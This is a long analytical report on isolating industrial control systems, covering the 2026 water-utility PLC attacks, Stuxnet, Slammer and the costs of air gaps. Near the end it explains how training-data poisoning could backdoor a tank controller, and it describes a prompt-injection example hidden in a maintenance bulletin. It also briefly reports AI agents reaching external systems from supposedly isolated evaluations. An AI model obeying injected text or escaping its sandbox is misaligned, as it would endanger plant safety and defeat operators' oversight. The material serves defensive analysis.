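The scans also do little to identify the victims. They cover every industry, and Censys stressed that exposed devices are not necessarily compromised. Forescout found 22 exposed Rockwell controllers in the attacked cities, 19 of them on the same mobile carrier's network. It could not confirm that attackers had accessed the controllers, and CyberScoop noted that Forescout did not say they belonged to the affected utilities. The two product families in the FBI and EPA notice made up about 58 per cent of the devices in Forescout's scan, so the attackers had many similar targets left.

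### What can be inferred about isolation

The main argument for isolation comes from how the attacks worked. In the agencies' accounts, the attackers connected to PLCs that accepted traffic from the internet. According to Forescout, they could have produced the publicly described effects without exploiting any software flaw, because a reachable PLC let them change its address and set a password. The malware in the second wave also sent commands directly to exposed machines and did not need to break in or steal a login. "Disrupting industrial equipment at scale now depends on exposure, not skill," Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR. None of these methods works as described if the PLC cannot receive traffic from the internet.

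To estimate how many attacks isolation prevents, researchers would need to compare the share of exposed plants that suffered an attack with the share of unexposed plants that did over the same months. Nobody has published either figure. Dividing CISA's 100 systems by Censys's 2,945 American addresses would not give the share for exposed plants, because Censys's scan covers one manufacturer across all industries, while CISA's count covers one industry.

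Exposed plants may also be weaker in other ways. A utility that leaves a PLC open to the internet may be more likely to keep the factory password, run equipment the manufacturer no longer supports and have no security staff. Some of its extra risk would then remain after it disconnected the PLC from the internet. CISA warned that the attackers targeted utilities of all sizes, including some with mature security, which suggests that neglect isn't the whole explanation but doesn't show how much of the extra risk comes from exposure alone.

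Attacks on isolated plants are probably harder to notice, too. According to a daily.dev summary of Dragos's annual report, fewer than 10 per cent of OT networks have any security monitoring, and 82 per cent of asset owners have no criteria for deciding when an anomaly deserves a security investigation. The lockouts in Minnesota were obvious, but a quiet intrusion into an unexposed plant might look like a faulty pump and so never be counted as an attack.

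Attackers also adapt. In July they had thousands of open controllers to target, so they had little reason to attempt anything harder. If every owner took their controllers off the internet, some attackers would give up, and others would try suppliers, office networks or stolen logins. Attacks would therefore fall by less than we would estimate from the July victims alone.

Some PLCs have a physical switch that could also have helped, even without isolation. In its "run" position, the switch blocks remote changes to the program and settings. The FBI and its partners advise owners to leave it there except during updates, and to check the program first, because the switch locks in whatever the PLC is running, including an attacker's changes. The PLC is still visible from the internet, but an intruder can do much less to it. Turning the switch costs nothing, but someone has to drive to the site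 whenever the program needs a change.

These gaps in the evidence are reasons not to put a percentage on the benefit of keeping a PLC off the internet, but they don't justify leaving one exposed.

### Why a gateway is not an air gap

The agencies' first instruction to water companies was to disconnect PLCs from the public internet, but they did not tell them to build air gaps. They expected many owners to keep remote access and route it through a gateway, firewall or VPN. In its August guidance, which Paganini quotes, CISA wrote that reducing exposure "does not mean disabling necessary remote access". For sites on cellular links, the FBI and its partners suggested options including private mobile networks and site-to-site VPNs.

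This is a realistic remedy for a utility with dozens of remote sites and a small staff. It would have stopped an attacker who searched the internet for PLCs and connected to them. But the gateway still accepts connections from outside, so an attacker can target it instead, using a stolen password or a flaw in its software.

In one reported instance during the 2026 campaign, the attackers installed remote-access software on the modems that connected victims' sites to the outside world, which gave them their own way back in, according to the FBI. The agencies now advise owners to update their modems, protect them with strong authentication and review their logs, just as they would for a computer.

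In December 2025, attackers struck distributed energy resources (small, scattered generating sites such as wind and solar farms) in Poland. Dragos attributes the attack to a group linked to Russia and calls it the first major coordinated cyberattack on such sites, according to daily.dev. Like water towers, these sites are numerous and often unstaffed, so their owners usually need a remote connection, which a firewall can restrict but not remove.

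Outside companies add more connections. Some service providers rely on the internet to monitor or maintain a plant's equipment and may not know that attackers are targeting that equipment, so the FBI and its partners ask owners to warn them. If an owner moves every PLC behind a gateway but gives a contractor permanent access, attackers could still reach the PLCs through the contractor's network. A vendor that hosts a plant's AI in the cloud would create the same risk.

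AI is likely to make these remaining connections harder to defend. NPR reported that advances in AI are making hacking easier for people of different skill levels and letting them work faster and at a larger scale. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told SecureWorld that AI helps attackers find exposed equipment, write attack code and combine several weaknesses, but said "the vulnerabilities were already there". The July attacks are consistent with her point, since they needed little skill.

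AI could have a larger effect on protected plants than on open PLCs, which are already easy to attack. Better tools mostly let an attacker reach more open PLCs sooner. A gateway protects a plant only while attackers lack the skill or patience to get through it, and AI can supply some of both. An air gap depends less on attackers' skill at breaking into networks, because they have to get something or someone across it.

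## How have isolated networks been breached?

In most documented breaches of air-gapped networks, someone with permission to be there plugged in an infected USB drive. Attackers have also used contractors' laptops and insiders' knowledge, and a worm once entered a nuclear plant through a data line that bypassed the firewall. Researchers have sent data out of isolated computers by radio, sound and heat, though there is no confirmed case of an attacker doing so. Using AI means that more files have to cross the gap, and some of these can do harm without containing malicious code.

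### Removable media

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malware then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 attacked Windows computers, used USB drives to carry data across the gap and did some form of spying. At least one could also sabotage equipment.

In most breaches of isolated networks, the attacker first infects an internet-connected computer with malware, for example through an email attachment. When an employee plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. The employee later plugs the drive into an isolated computer, where the malware runs by exploiting a flaw in Windows or because someone opens a disguised file. It collects documents and hides them on the drive. When the drive is plugged back into the first computer, that computer sends the documents to the attacker.

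About half of the 17 could only send data out. The others could also bring in commands on the drive, but only when somebody next carried it across. That delay may be acceptable for stealing documents, but it makes the method poorly suited to operating a valve.

ESET's count is probably too low. Security companies find much of their malware through products that send data back from customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send any. Several of the 17 were active for years before anyone exposed them. The count may also overstate the share that used USB drives, because malware that travels by drive often leaves traces on connected computers too, while an attack that never touched a connected computer would be harder to find.

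Later cases follow the same pattern. A group called GoldenJackal stole information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean campaign with new tools for attacking air-gapped networks, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. SecurityWeek reported that one tool replaces the files on a USB drive with shortcuts that run malware when opened, and another relays commands and stolen data.

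Japan's army had a similar failure on a closed network that holds classified information. In February 2025, a soldier near Osaka complained of a slow computer, and a scan found malware that had arrived on a USB drive. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) reported that six of eight drives carried the malware, and that the army had used them for nearly a year and connected them to more than 50 computers.

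The army was first reported to have received the drives during earthquake relief. In September 2026 it announced that one of its own members had brought them in outside normal procurement, according to *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site. The army could not establish where the drives came from, and nobody had scanned them before use. A waterworks that updates its AI by drive also depends on its staff to use only the drive reserved for updates and to scan it every time.

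### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reprogrammed the PLCs at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The two most detailed accounts are *Stuxnet Dossier*, by the security company Symantec, and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the control-system specialist Ralph Langner. They agree on most of what the code does but differ on how one of its attacks deceived the operators.

An early version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007, according to *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues. It spread only through infected project files, which engineers use to program PLCs, so someone had to bring one to an engineer's computer and open it there. A version from 2009 could also copy itself over local networks and onto USB drives.

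Each copy of Stuxnet's later versions recorded the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of them, the same USB drive had infected three computers.

Langner concludes that the attackers targeted contractors, whose laptops had weaker protection than the plant. The contractors would sooner or later bring these laptops inside and connect them to the plant's most important systems. Symantec also considers a contractor or an insider likely, and thinks that the malware was carried on a USB drive to a computer that was never connected to an untrusted network. It labels this scenario speculation. The route into Natanz is therefore inferred from the code and the pattern of infections, but the two analyses support each other.

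Parts of Stuxnet also carried valid digital signatures. The attackers had obtained the signing certificates of two hardware companies, so Windows accepted these parts as legitimate drivers. A plant that checks the signature on a new AI model could likewise accept a malicious one if someone stole the developer's signing key.

#### The pressure attack

Natanz used centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier atoms. Each group of 164 connected centrifuges, called a cascade, had 15 stages. Iran's centrifuges followed an old design and broke often, so a protection system closed valves around any machine that vibrated too much, which let the others keep running. If closing the valves raised the pressure in a stage above its setpoint, an exhaust valve opened and released gas.

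The early version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. Its code sat inside the PLC, between the normal control program and the sensors and valves. Most of the time, it passed every signal through unchanged.

When the plant reached certain conditions, the code recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds. It then closed valves at both ends of the cascade, so gas kept flowing in but could not leave, and the pressure rose. The exhaust valves should have opened. Langner thinks, but is not certain, that they stayed shut because the code had changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal.

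During the attack, the code replayed the 21 seconds of recorded readings in a loop. The control room screens showed normal operation, and alarms that relied on those readings did not sound. The PLC's own control program also received the false readings and kept responding to them, but its commands no longer reached the valves. An AI that took its data from this PLC would have received the same recording.

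Symantec found a disabled copy of this attack in the later versions. Each attack in that copy affected 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade and lasted about seven minutes, followed by a wait of around 35 days. Langner points out that the attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He infers that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early and make the failures look like poor engineering.

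#### The speed attack

The later version changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. It first monitored them for about 13 days to confirm that they were running normally, then raised their speed from the usual 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 (which Symantec gives as 1,410 hertz) for 15 minutes.

About 27 days later, the code slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop, at 120 revolutions per minute, and brought them back up over a total of 50 minutes. A rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds, and each pass through one of them can break it. The code then alternated between the two attacks, about a month apart.

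In both accounts, operators would have seen a steady, normal speed on their screens, but the accounts differ on how this happened. Symantec reports that Stuxnet recorded the earlier speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner says that only the pressure attack used a replay. In his account, the speed attack suspended the PLC's normal program, so the last normal speeds stayed in the PLC's memory and the screens kept showing them. A frozen value would not have looked suspicious, because the speed of these machines hardly changes in normal operation.

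Stuxnet also hid from the engineers by showing them a clean copy of a PLC's program when they inspected it from an infected computer. Symantec adds that the attack suspended code that may have handled emergency shutdowns, so operators who noticed a problem might have been unable to stop the machines safely. Langner notes, however, that anyone in the centrifuge hall who took off their ear protection would have heard the change in speed.

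#### How much the air gap helped

The damage Stuxnet did remains uncertain. Langner estimates that it set back Iran's programme by two years, but he also writes that no outsider knows how many PLCs it infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock.

Stuxnet got into Natanz despite the plant's isolation, but the isolation made the attack much harder. The attackers could not count on sending commands to a computer inside the plant, so they had to build the whole attack into the malware beforehand. This required detailed knowledge of the plant's valves, sensors and settings. Langner argues that they must also have tested the attack on a working copy of a cascade, filled with real uranium gas. Even then, a change in the number of centrifuges per cascade would have made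 the pressure attack useless. The attackers also had no technical way to call Stuxnet off once it was in a PLC.

Langner thinks people who emphasised air gaps after Stuxnet misunderstood how the attack worked. He is right that an air gap gives little protection against a trusted contractor with an infected laptop. But the 2026 attacks on American water systems support isolation, because those attackers needed only an exposed PLC and the manufacturer's software. Langner himself expects most imitators to look for plentiful, easy-to-reach targets. An air gap makes a plant less attractive to them, though it may not protect one that a government has singled out.

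Contractors also carried Stuxnet out of Natanz. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Langner explains that contractors at Natanz also worked for other clients and connected the same laptops to those clients' networks. One infected supplier can therefore endanger several isolated plants, including ones the attacker has never heard of.

### Connections nobody recorded

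A network can also have a connection that the people responsible for it don't know about, such as the undocumented cellular modems in the 2026 water attacks. In an earlier case, a worm called Slammer infected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on 25 January 2003. Slammer sent copies of itself to random internet addresses, not to the plant specifically, and infected any server with a certain flaw in its database software.

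Davis-Besse had no air gap, but staff believed that a firewall protected the plant's network, OODA Loop (2003) reported. The firewall blocked the type of traffic that Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied software to the plant's owner had a dedicated data line that joined the owner's network behind the firewall. Slammer infected the consultant's server, travelled down this line to the owner's network and spread from there to the plant.

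The worm produced so much traffic that the plant's computers could no longer communicate. According to an NRC information notice (2003), operators lost the display of the plant's safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the computer that monitors the process for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The control and protection systems kept working, as did an analogue backup for the safety display.

The plant was also unusually safe at the time. It had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of the reactor vessel, and there was no fuel in the reactor. According to the regulator, quoted by CBS News, operators used the two lost systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but neither formally counted as safety equipment. In a letter to the NRC, Representative Edward Markey asked what would have happened if the reactor had been fuelled and running,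 and said that future worms would not be limited to plants with empty reactors.

Better record-keeping might have prevented the infection. Almost a year earlier, the NRC had warned plants about connections that bypass their defences. The owner's IT department dealt with the warning but did not tell the engineers who ran the plant's computers. Those engineers also did not know about a six-month-old software patch that would have stopped the worm. Afterwards, the plant required a record of every external connection and put a second firewall between its network and the company's.

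An AI that drew its data from the process computer would have received none for six hours, even though Slammer didn't change any setpoints or falsify any readings.

### Insiders

Some of the malware in ESET's review never used an internet-connected computer. In those rarer cases, the evidence suggests that a person on site prepared the USB drive, ran the malware on the isolated computer and collected the stolen files. An air gap offers little protection against such a person, who already has access to the isolated computer.

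The best-known insider attack on a plant, described in Slay and Miller's *Lessons Learned from the Maroochy Water Breach* (2007), took place in 2000 in Maroochy Shire, Australia. The attacker had worked for the company that installed the sewage system's radio controls, and the local council had turned him down for a job. Over about two months, he used a laptop and radio equipment to send false commands to the pumping stations at least 46 times, and hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage flowed into parks and rivers. He could do this without the internet because he knew the system and could drive within radio range of it. The system was not truly air-gapped, because it used radio links, but many water companies have similar links today.

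Malicious insiders are probably a small part of the problem. Langner argues that people who unknowingly carry in malware matter far more, and the case of the contractors at Natanz supports his argument.

### Signals that leak through the gap

A computer gives off radio waves, sound and heat as it runs. Malware can vary one of these to encode data, much as a person sends Morse code with a torch, and a nearby device can detect the pattern. Security researchers call this a covert channel.

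Much of the research comes from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *AirHopper* (2014) used a computer's display cable as a crude radio transmitter and received the signal on a mobile phone. *Fansmitter* (2016) varied the speed of a cooling fan so that a phone's microphone could pick up the difference. *BitWhisper* (2015) heated one computer and read the change from the temperature sensors of the computer next to it. The last column below gives the shortest time in which each method could send a 256-bit encryption key.

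| Experiment | Signal | Highest speed | Greatest distance | Time to send the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper | Radio | 480 bits a second | 7 metres | About half a second |
| Fansmitter | Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | 8 metres | 17 minutes |
| BitWhisper | Heat | 8 bits an hour | 40 centimetres | 32 hours |

New channels still appear regularly. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one that uses a computer's control over USB power, for example by changing how a connected phone charges. Like the others, it works only on a computer the attacker has already compromised.

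Covert channels matter more for stealing secrets than for taking over a plant, mainly because the attacker must first get malware across the gap by some other route, usually a drive or a contractor. Malware that has reached a PLC can carry its instructions with it, as Stuxnet did, and doesn't need a slow radio link to the outside. A spy still needs a way to get the stolen data out.

Sending commands into an isolated machine is even harder than getting data out. The machine needs a sensor that can pick up the signal and malware already monitoring for it. BitWhisper worked in both directions, but only at eight bits an hour and with another infected computer within arm's reach.

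Even for theft, the slow speed of these methods limits what an attacker can take. All three can send a password or a key, but a small AI model of 40 megabytes would take almost eight days over AirHopper at its top speed, and the phone would have to stay within seven metres throughout.

ESET found no case in which any of the 17 sets of malware used such a channel. It mentions alleged sightings elsewhere, but nobody has publicly analysed and confirmed any of them. These channels would be hard to detect, so the lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove that nobody uses them. Still, ESET's advice to deal with USB drives first seems right for a waterworks or a factory.

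### What AI adds to the cargo

Stuxnet crossed the air gap because people had a legitimate reason to carry project files and laptops into the plant. A plant that uses a learned model has to bring in more, including new versions of the model and perhaps documents for a language model to read. An attacker can tamper with this material before staff carry it into the plant.

An attacker could alter some of the records a developer uses to train the water tank's model, so that a rare combination of water temperature and inflow always goes with a very low target level. The trained model may behave well in every test that lacks this combination, then drain the tank when it occurs. Researchers call the tampering data poisoning and the hidden response a backdoor. The PLC's upper limit of 3.2 metres would not help, because the harmful target is too low. The plant would also need to set a minimum level.

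Poisoning a model's training data may take surprisingly few altered records. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added training documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 documents did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, which was more than 20 times as long as the smallest model's.

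If plant models behave the same way, a long archive of clean records will not protect against a small number of bad ones. It is uncertain whether they do, because the experiment used text and a backdoor that only spoils the output, whereas a model like K-water's is much smaller and learns from measurements. An attacker would also need access to the plant's records, and getting it is harder than posting text on a public website. Even so, the result is a reason to control who can change the historian's data, however much of it there is.

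Inspecting the data may not reveal the problem either. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists, which never mentioned owls, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model, so it does not apply to ordinary sensor records, but it could matter to a plant whose developer trains one model on another's output.

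Attackers can also use the model file itself, because some common file formats can contain code that runs as soon as a computer opens the file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on the sharing site Hugging Face that contained hidden code of this kind, which the site's scanner had not flagged. The code tried to connect to the attacker. An air gap would have blocked that connection, but it would not stop code written to act without one. Plants can avoid this risk by accepting only formats that store numbers and no code. However, as with any model update, the virus scan and signature check would still miss harmful numbers that an attacker had put in the file before the developer signed it.

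Language models create a third opening through prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document as an instruction. A supplier's maintenance bulletin might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white page, for any AI reading it to recommend a higher alarm limit. A virus scanner would not flag the file, because it contains only text. If the model can change settings, the bulletin is in effect a way to send commands into an isolated plant.

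An AI system may also cross a boundary by itself. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents in supposedly isolated evaluations had reached external systems earlier that year.

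## What does isolation cost?

An owner buys isolation equipment once, but isolation continually takes staff time and causes delays. An AI controller's model also becomes less accurate while new data and updates wait for someone to carry them across the gap. Few cost figures are public. In the most detailed government guide, published with CISA and other partners on 28 July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells owners to expect "time and resource investment" but gives no prices.

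### Equipment and on-site computing

A data diode is only part of the cost of isolation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre counts a control network as physically separate only if it shares no active equipment with other networks, so the plant needs its own switches, routers and servers. It also needs its own services that the office network often provides, such as the login directory, the backup store and the clock signal that synchronizes its computers. If the login directory stays on the office side, operators may be unable to log in to SCADA during an emergency disconnection.

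Installing a diode also takes skill. The centre warns that a badly deployed diode can harm operations by dropping acknowledgements that some programs need, and tells owners to consult specialists first.

Water and grid companies also have to pay for isolation at each remote site. Where they have to use a telecoms company's network, the centre wants a dedicated encryption device on each link and advises against relying on the encryption built into control equipment. For the 16 Plymouth sites that July's attack affected, that would mean 17 devices, one for each site and one for the control room.

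If the model only picks a setpoint every few minutes, running it on site may add only the cost of an ordinary server and a spare. A large language model needs much more computing power. In either case, the plant can no longer share the cost of hardware and specialists with a cloud vendor's other customers.

### Travel, patches and monitoring

Suppose a fault takes 20 minutes to fix, remotely or on site, and the vendor's engineer works two hours' drive away. Without remote access, the engineer spends 4 hours and 20 minutes on the job, including the drive both ways, and the plant waits two hours before the repair starts. Ten such faults a year would take about 43 hours of the engineer's time instead of about three. This would make little difference to a refinery with its own engineers on site, but it might matter to a rural water company.

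The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that isolated systems can also fall behind on patches, and that the computer that scans incoming drives may miss its own updates. That computer could then fail to detect new malware just when the plant depends most on drives.

Isolation is only partly to blame for old software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* explains that owners depend on one vendor's firmware (the software built into a device) for 15 to 30 years and cannot take some devices offline to update them. Even a connected plant would often have to wait for its next shutdown to install updates.

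The backlog of patches may soon grow. Forty vendors, some in industrial automation, received early access to Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is good at finding software flaws, and the Cloud Security Alliance expects many critical firmware patches to arrive at once. An isolated plant can take longer to install them because attackers on the internet can't reach its devices. But malware brought in on a drive could still exploit the unpatched flaws.

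An air gap also cuts the plant off from any central team that monitors several sites for intruders. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which specialised OT detection tools found 38 per cent of reported incidents and human operators noticed 20 per cent. An air-gapped plant can run such tools itself, but it needs someone on site who understands the alerts. An outward diode avoids most of this problem because it lets the logs out.

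The owner must also keep checking that the gap exists. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends regular tests of whether computers on one side can reach the other. Many owners would struggle to say what to test, because 68 per cent of critical infrastructure leaders cannot see every device connected to their networks, according to a survey reported in *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026).

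### How a model goes stale

Model drift is the loss of a model's accuracy after a plant changes. For example, it could occur at a waterworks after the company installs a larger pump to send water from the tank to the town and supply a new housing estate.

The tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, so 100 cubic metres of water raises the level by one metre. With the old pump, 60 cubic metres an hour entered the tank during the three-hour morning peak and 100 left it. The level fell by 0.4 metres an hour, or 1.2 metres in all. The AI learned from years of such mornings that an overnight target of 2.8 metres was enough. That target left 1.6 metres after the peak, just above the 1.5 metres that the company keeps for firefighting.

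The new pump takes out 110 cubic metres an hour. The level now falls by 0.5 metres an hour, or 1.5 metres over the peak, so a tank that starts at 2.8 metres ends at 1.3. The target should be 3.0 metres, but the AI still chooses 2.8 because its training records predate the pump. Every sensor reading is accurate and the target is within the PLC's limits, but the town is 20 cubic metres short of firefighting water every morning.

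Isolation makes it take longer to correct the model after the plant installs a new pump. Suppose the plant sends out its records every three months, and training, testing and delivering a new model takes another month. If the pump starts work the day after a set of records leaves, the town could go about four months with too little water in reserve. A developer with a live connection might see the problem within days, but would still need some weeks of records from the new pump before retraining the model.

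An outward diode would let the developer see the low levels immediately, and only the new model would have to be carried in by hand. A cheaper remedy is for the plant's engineers to set a minimum target of 3.0 metres in the PLC on the day they install the pump, which they can do if someone tells them how the AI uses the tank.

Falling back to a simpler mode does not always help. Security Buzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology* lists manual control and a frozen setting among the safe states for a plant when its model develops a fault. In the tank example, freezing the setting at 2.8 metres would preserve the error. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, Rob Demain, who runs the security provider e2e-assure, warns that drift can lead to unsafe control actions. The tank is a mild example because the shortfall matters only in a fire.

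### Disconnecting in an emergency

Most plants will keep some connections in normal times, so CISA wants them to be able to cut these connections in a crisis. Its CI Fortify programme, launched on 5 May 2026, asks operators of critical infrastructure to be capable of isolation and recovery. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes isolation as running without outside networks and suppliers, and recovery as restoring damaged systems while still isolated.

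Operators should be ready to run their systems in isolation for weeks or months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure*. They should also assume that phone and internet links are unreliable and that intruders may already be inside the control network, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

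The July guide turns this into a plan. Operators identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, and work out how much power or water their most important customers need. They then map every connection to those systems, build points where staff can cut them, and test the result. The guide recommends testing all vital systems together, because a test of one may miss its dependence on another. Its example, for a fictional electricity company, has five stages:

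1. Remote workers lose access to the control network.
2. Staff on the premises lose remote access too.
3. The company cuts all connections between the control network and other networks.
4. It cuts lower-priority links to other control networks.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

An AI in the cloud would lose contact with the plant by the third stage. An AI on a server inside the control network could keep working through all five stages, unless it needed outside data such as a weather forecast.

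The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that even a planned disconnection interrupts the automatic exchange of data with other utilities and with the organisations that schedule power, so staff have to do some of that work by hand. In a crisis, operators would also compete for the same vendors, fuel and chemicals. Some may be slow to start disconnecting, since few organisations can reach their critical equipment right away when the main network fails (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most CIOs and CISOs expect to contain attacks*).

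#### Running the plant by hand

If a plant's SCADA software and PLCs need nothing from outside, the screens keep working during isolation and operators don't have to run the whole plant by hand. Manual operation is the next fallback. CISA, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, advises operators to prepare for it "in case isolation fails and components are rendered inoperable".

Few operators seem ready to run critical processes manually for long. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central SCADA or a DCS. Only 15 per cent said they were fully capable, 34 per cent said partially, and 40 per cent did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). The OT Cybersecurity Coalition, a US industry group, cited the 15 per cent figure in a November report urging policymakers to prioritise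 resilience (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

The other 85 per cent would not necessarily have to shut down. The largest group didn't know, and respondents were giving opinions of their own plants, not test results. Seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools, also sponsored the survey. Still, not knowing is a problem for an operator who may have to disconnect at short notice. In 2023, 56 per cent of respondents to a SANS Institute survey had practised a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. The two results are compatible because a plan may cover an afternoon but not two days.

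Security executives are more optimistic. In a separate SANS survey, all who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office systems. Of these, 38 per cent expected it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62 per cent temporarily on manual controls. Losing office systems is easier to withstand than losing SCADA, however, and SANS does not say how many executives took part. The plant managers and frontline operators who would operate the manual controls are required to attend only 58 per cent of the executives' emergency exercises.

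Manual operation also depends on a few experienced people. In the main survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* that SANS wants operators to rehearse at least once a year with the staff who would run the plant by hand.

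AI could make this harder, because operators get less practice when a model does the work. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes. At that rate, 48 hours without automation would require 192 rounds of adjustment, perhaps by people who had not done the job for four years.

In July 2026, several American water utilities had to find out how well they could manage. Some switched to manual mode, as Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reports, and Braham's crews took the treatment plant offline to look for the fault, according to Water Online's *Who's Watching The PLCs?*

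Most of the Minnesota towns coped, but water systems tolerate delays better than power grids do. A full tower can supply a town while someone drives to a pump. A grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second, which leaves operators far less time to coordinate by phone.

### Is full isolation realistic?

In the years after Stuxnet, the control engineer Eric Byres wrote in a *SCADA Security* blog post that security experts had "given up on the myth of the air gap". He had searched for security bloggers who still supported air gaps and found none. Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro, whom Byres had quoted as a supporter, wrote to say that talking to vendors and plant operators had changed his mind.

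Critics of air-gapping argue that every plant needs files from outside, and that the drives and laptops that carry them across the gap are harder to monitor than a firewall. An owner who trusts the gap may also neglect the equipment behind it.

One of Byres's readers described a plant where the operator computers may have been air-gapped but the controllers were not. The two computers had no working USB ports and no link to other networks, and staff made backups only on new blank discs. But a separate cable carried readings from the controllers to the company's record system through a device on the office network.

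Other readers defended isolation as one measure among several. One had joined a project that banned any connection between plant and business networks and used data diodes to get plant data out. The nuclear industry makes a similar case for strict separation. A wrong rule or a software flaw can open a firewall but can't reverse a hardware diode, so the diode blocks every attack that needs a live inbound connection, including remote logins with stolen passwords and the methods used against exposed PLCs in 2026.

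As critics say, many supposedly isolated systems still have outside connections. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a SANS survey of 330 professionals in which 31 per cent had no central inventory of the remote access points to their control systems, or no inventory at all. Without an inventory, an owner cannot know that every connection is closed. This is a reason to look for forgotten connections, but incomplete separation can still help, as it did at Natanz, where an imperfect air gap made the attack much harder.

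The evidence on neglect is weaker. The unscanned drives on the Japanese army's closed network fit the argument, but many PLCs on the open internet in 2026 lacked even a firewall, so neglect is clearly not limited to isolated plants. Nobody seems to have compared how well isolated and connected plants maintain their equipment. Both sides also have commercial interests. The post appeared on the site of Tofino Security, which sells industrial firewalls, and diode makers benefit from the opposite view.

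The defenders' argument holds where the diode is the only path between the plant and the outside, and the plant needs no live data from outside. Reactor safety systems come close to this, because they change rarely and have staff on site day and night. The argument does not account for infected drives or contractors' laptops, so it weakens when a plant adds a learned model that needs regular updates, which may be brought in on those devices.

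Whether strict separation is realistic therefore depends on the plant:

| Type of plant | Is full isolation realistic? | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety systems | Yes | Use an air gap or outward diode, and control drives and laptops |
| Factory or refinery on one site | Often, once it has its own login, backup and clock services | Run the AI on site and send data out through a diode |
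| Water or grid company with many remote sites | Rarely at every site | Use dedicated fibre or encrypted links, and prepare to cut outside connections |
| Service that depends on the internet to operate | No | Strengthen the boundary and practise rebuilding systems quickly |

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in The IT Nerd, points out that owners cannot isolate certain decades-old systems from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. They may have to put off separating these systems until they replace the equipment.

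### Why small utilities face a different choice

A large utility can compare data diodes, buffer zones and private fibre, and has engineers to install them. A small water company is more likely to be choosing between connecting a site by cellular modem and sending an employee there. It may have no security staff and leave the choice of modem to a contractor.

Small utilities also have fewer customers to share the cost. If a project costs $50,000, a company with 100,000 households needs 50 cents from each, while one with 500 households needs $100. Larger companies have trouble getting money too. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* blames boards and regulatory commissions for limiting what operators can spend on OT security. In the 2025 survey, Christopher found that the most common obstacle to securing remote access was a lack of time, budget or staff, named by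 60 per cent of respondents.

A small waterworks does have the advantage that its equipment is often simple enough to run by hand. It may also gain little from an AI controller, and it can avoid new connections by not buying one that needs the cloud. At its existing sites, money is better spent first on moving the modems off the public internet than on a data diode.

The 2026 proposals would help only in part. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the OT Cyber Coalition published on 17 November, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The recommendations include better funding for operators with few resources and protection for old systems that nobody can patch. Strand said that the advice in such reports is good but 15 or 20 years late, and that the reports rarely give operators a realistic way to follow it.

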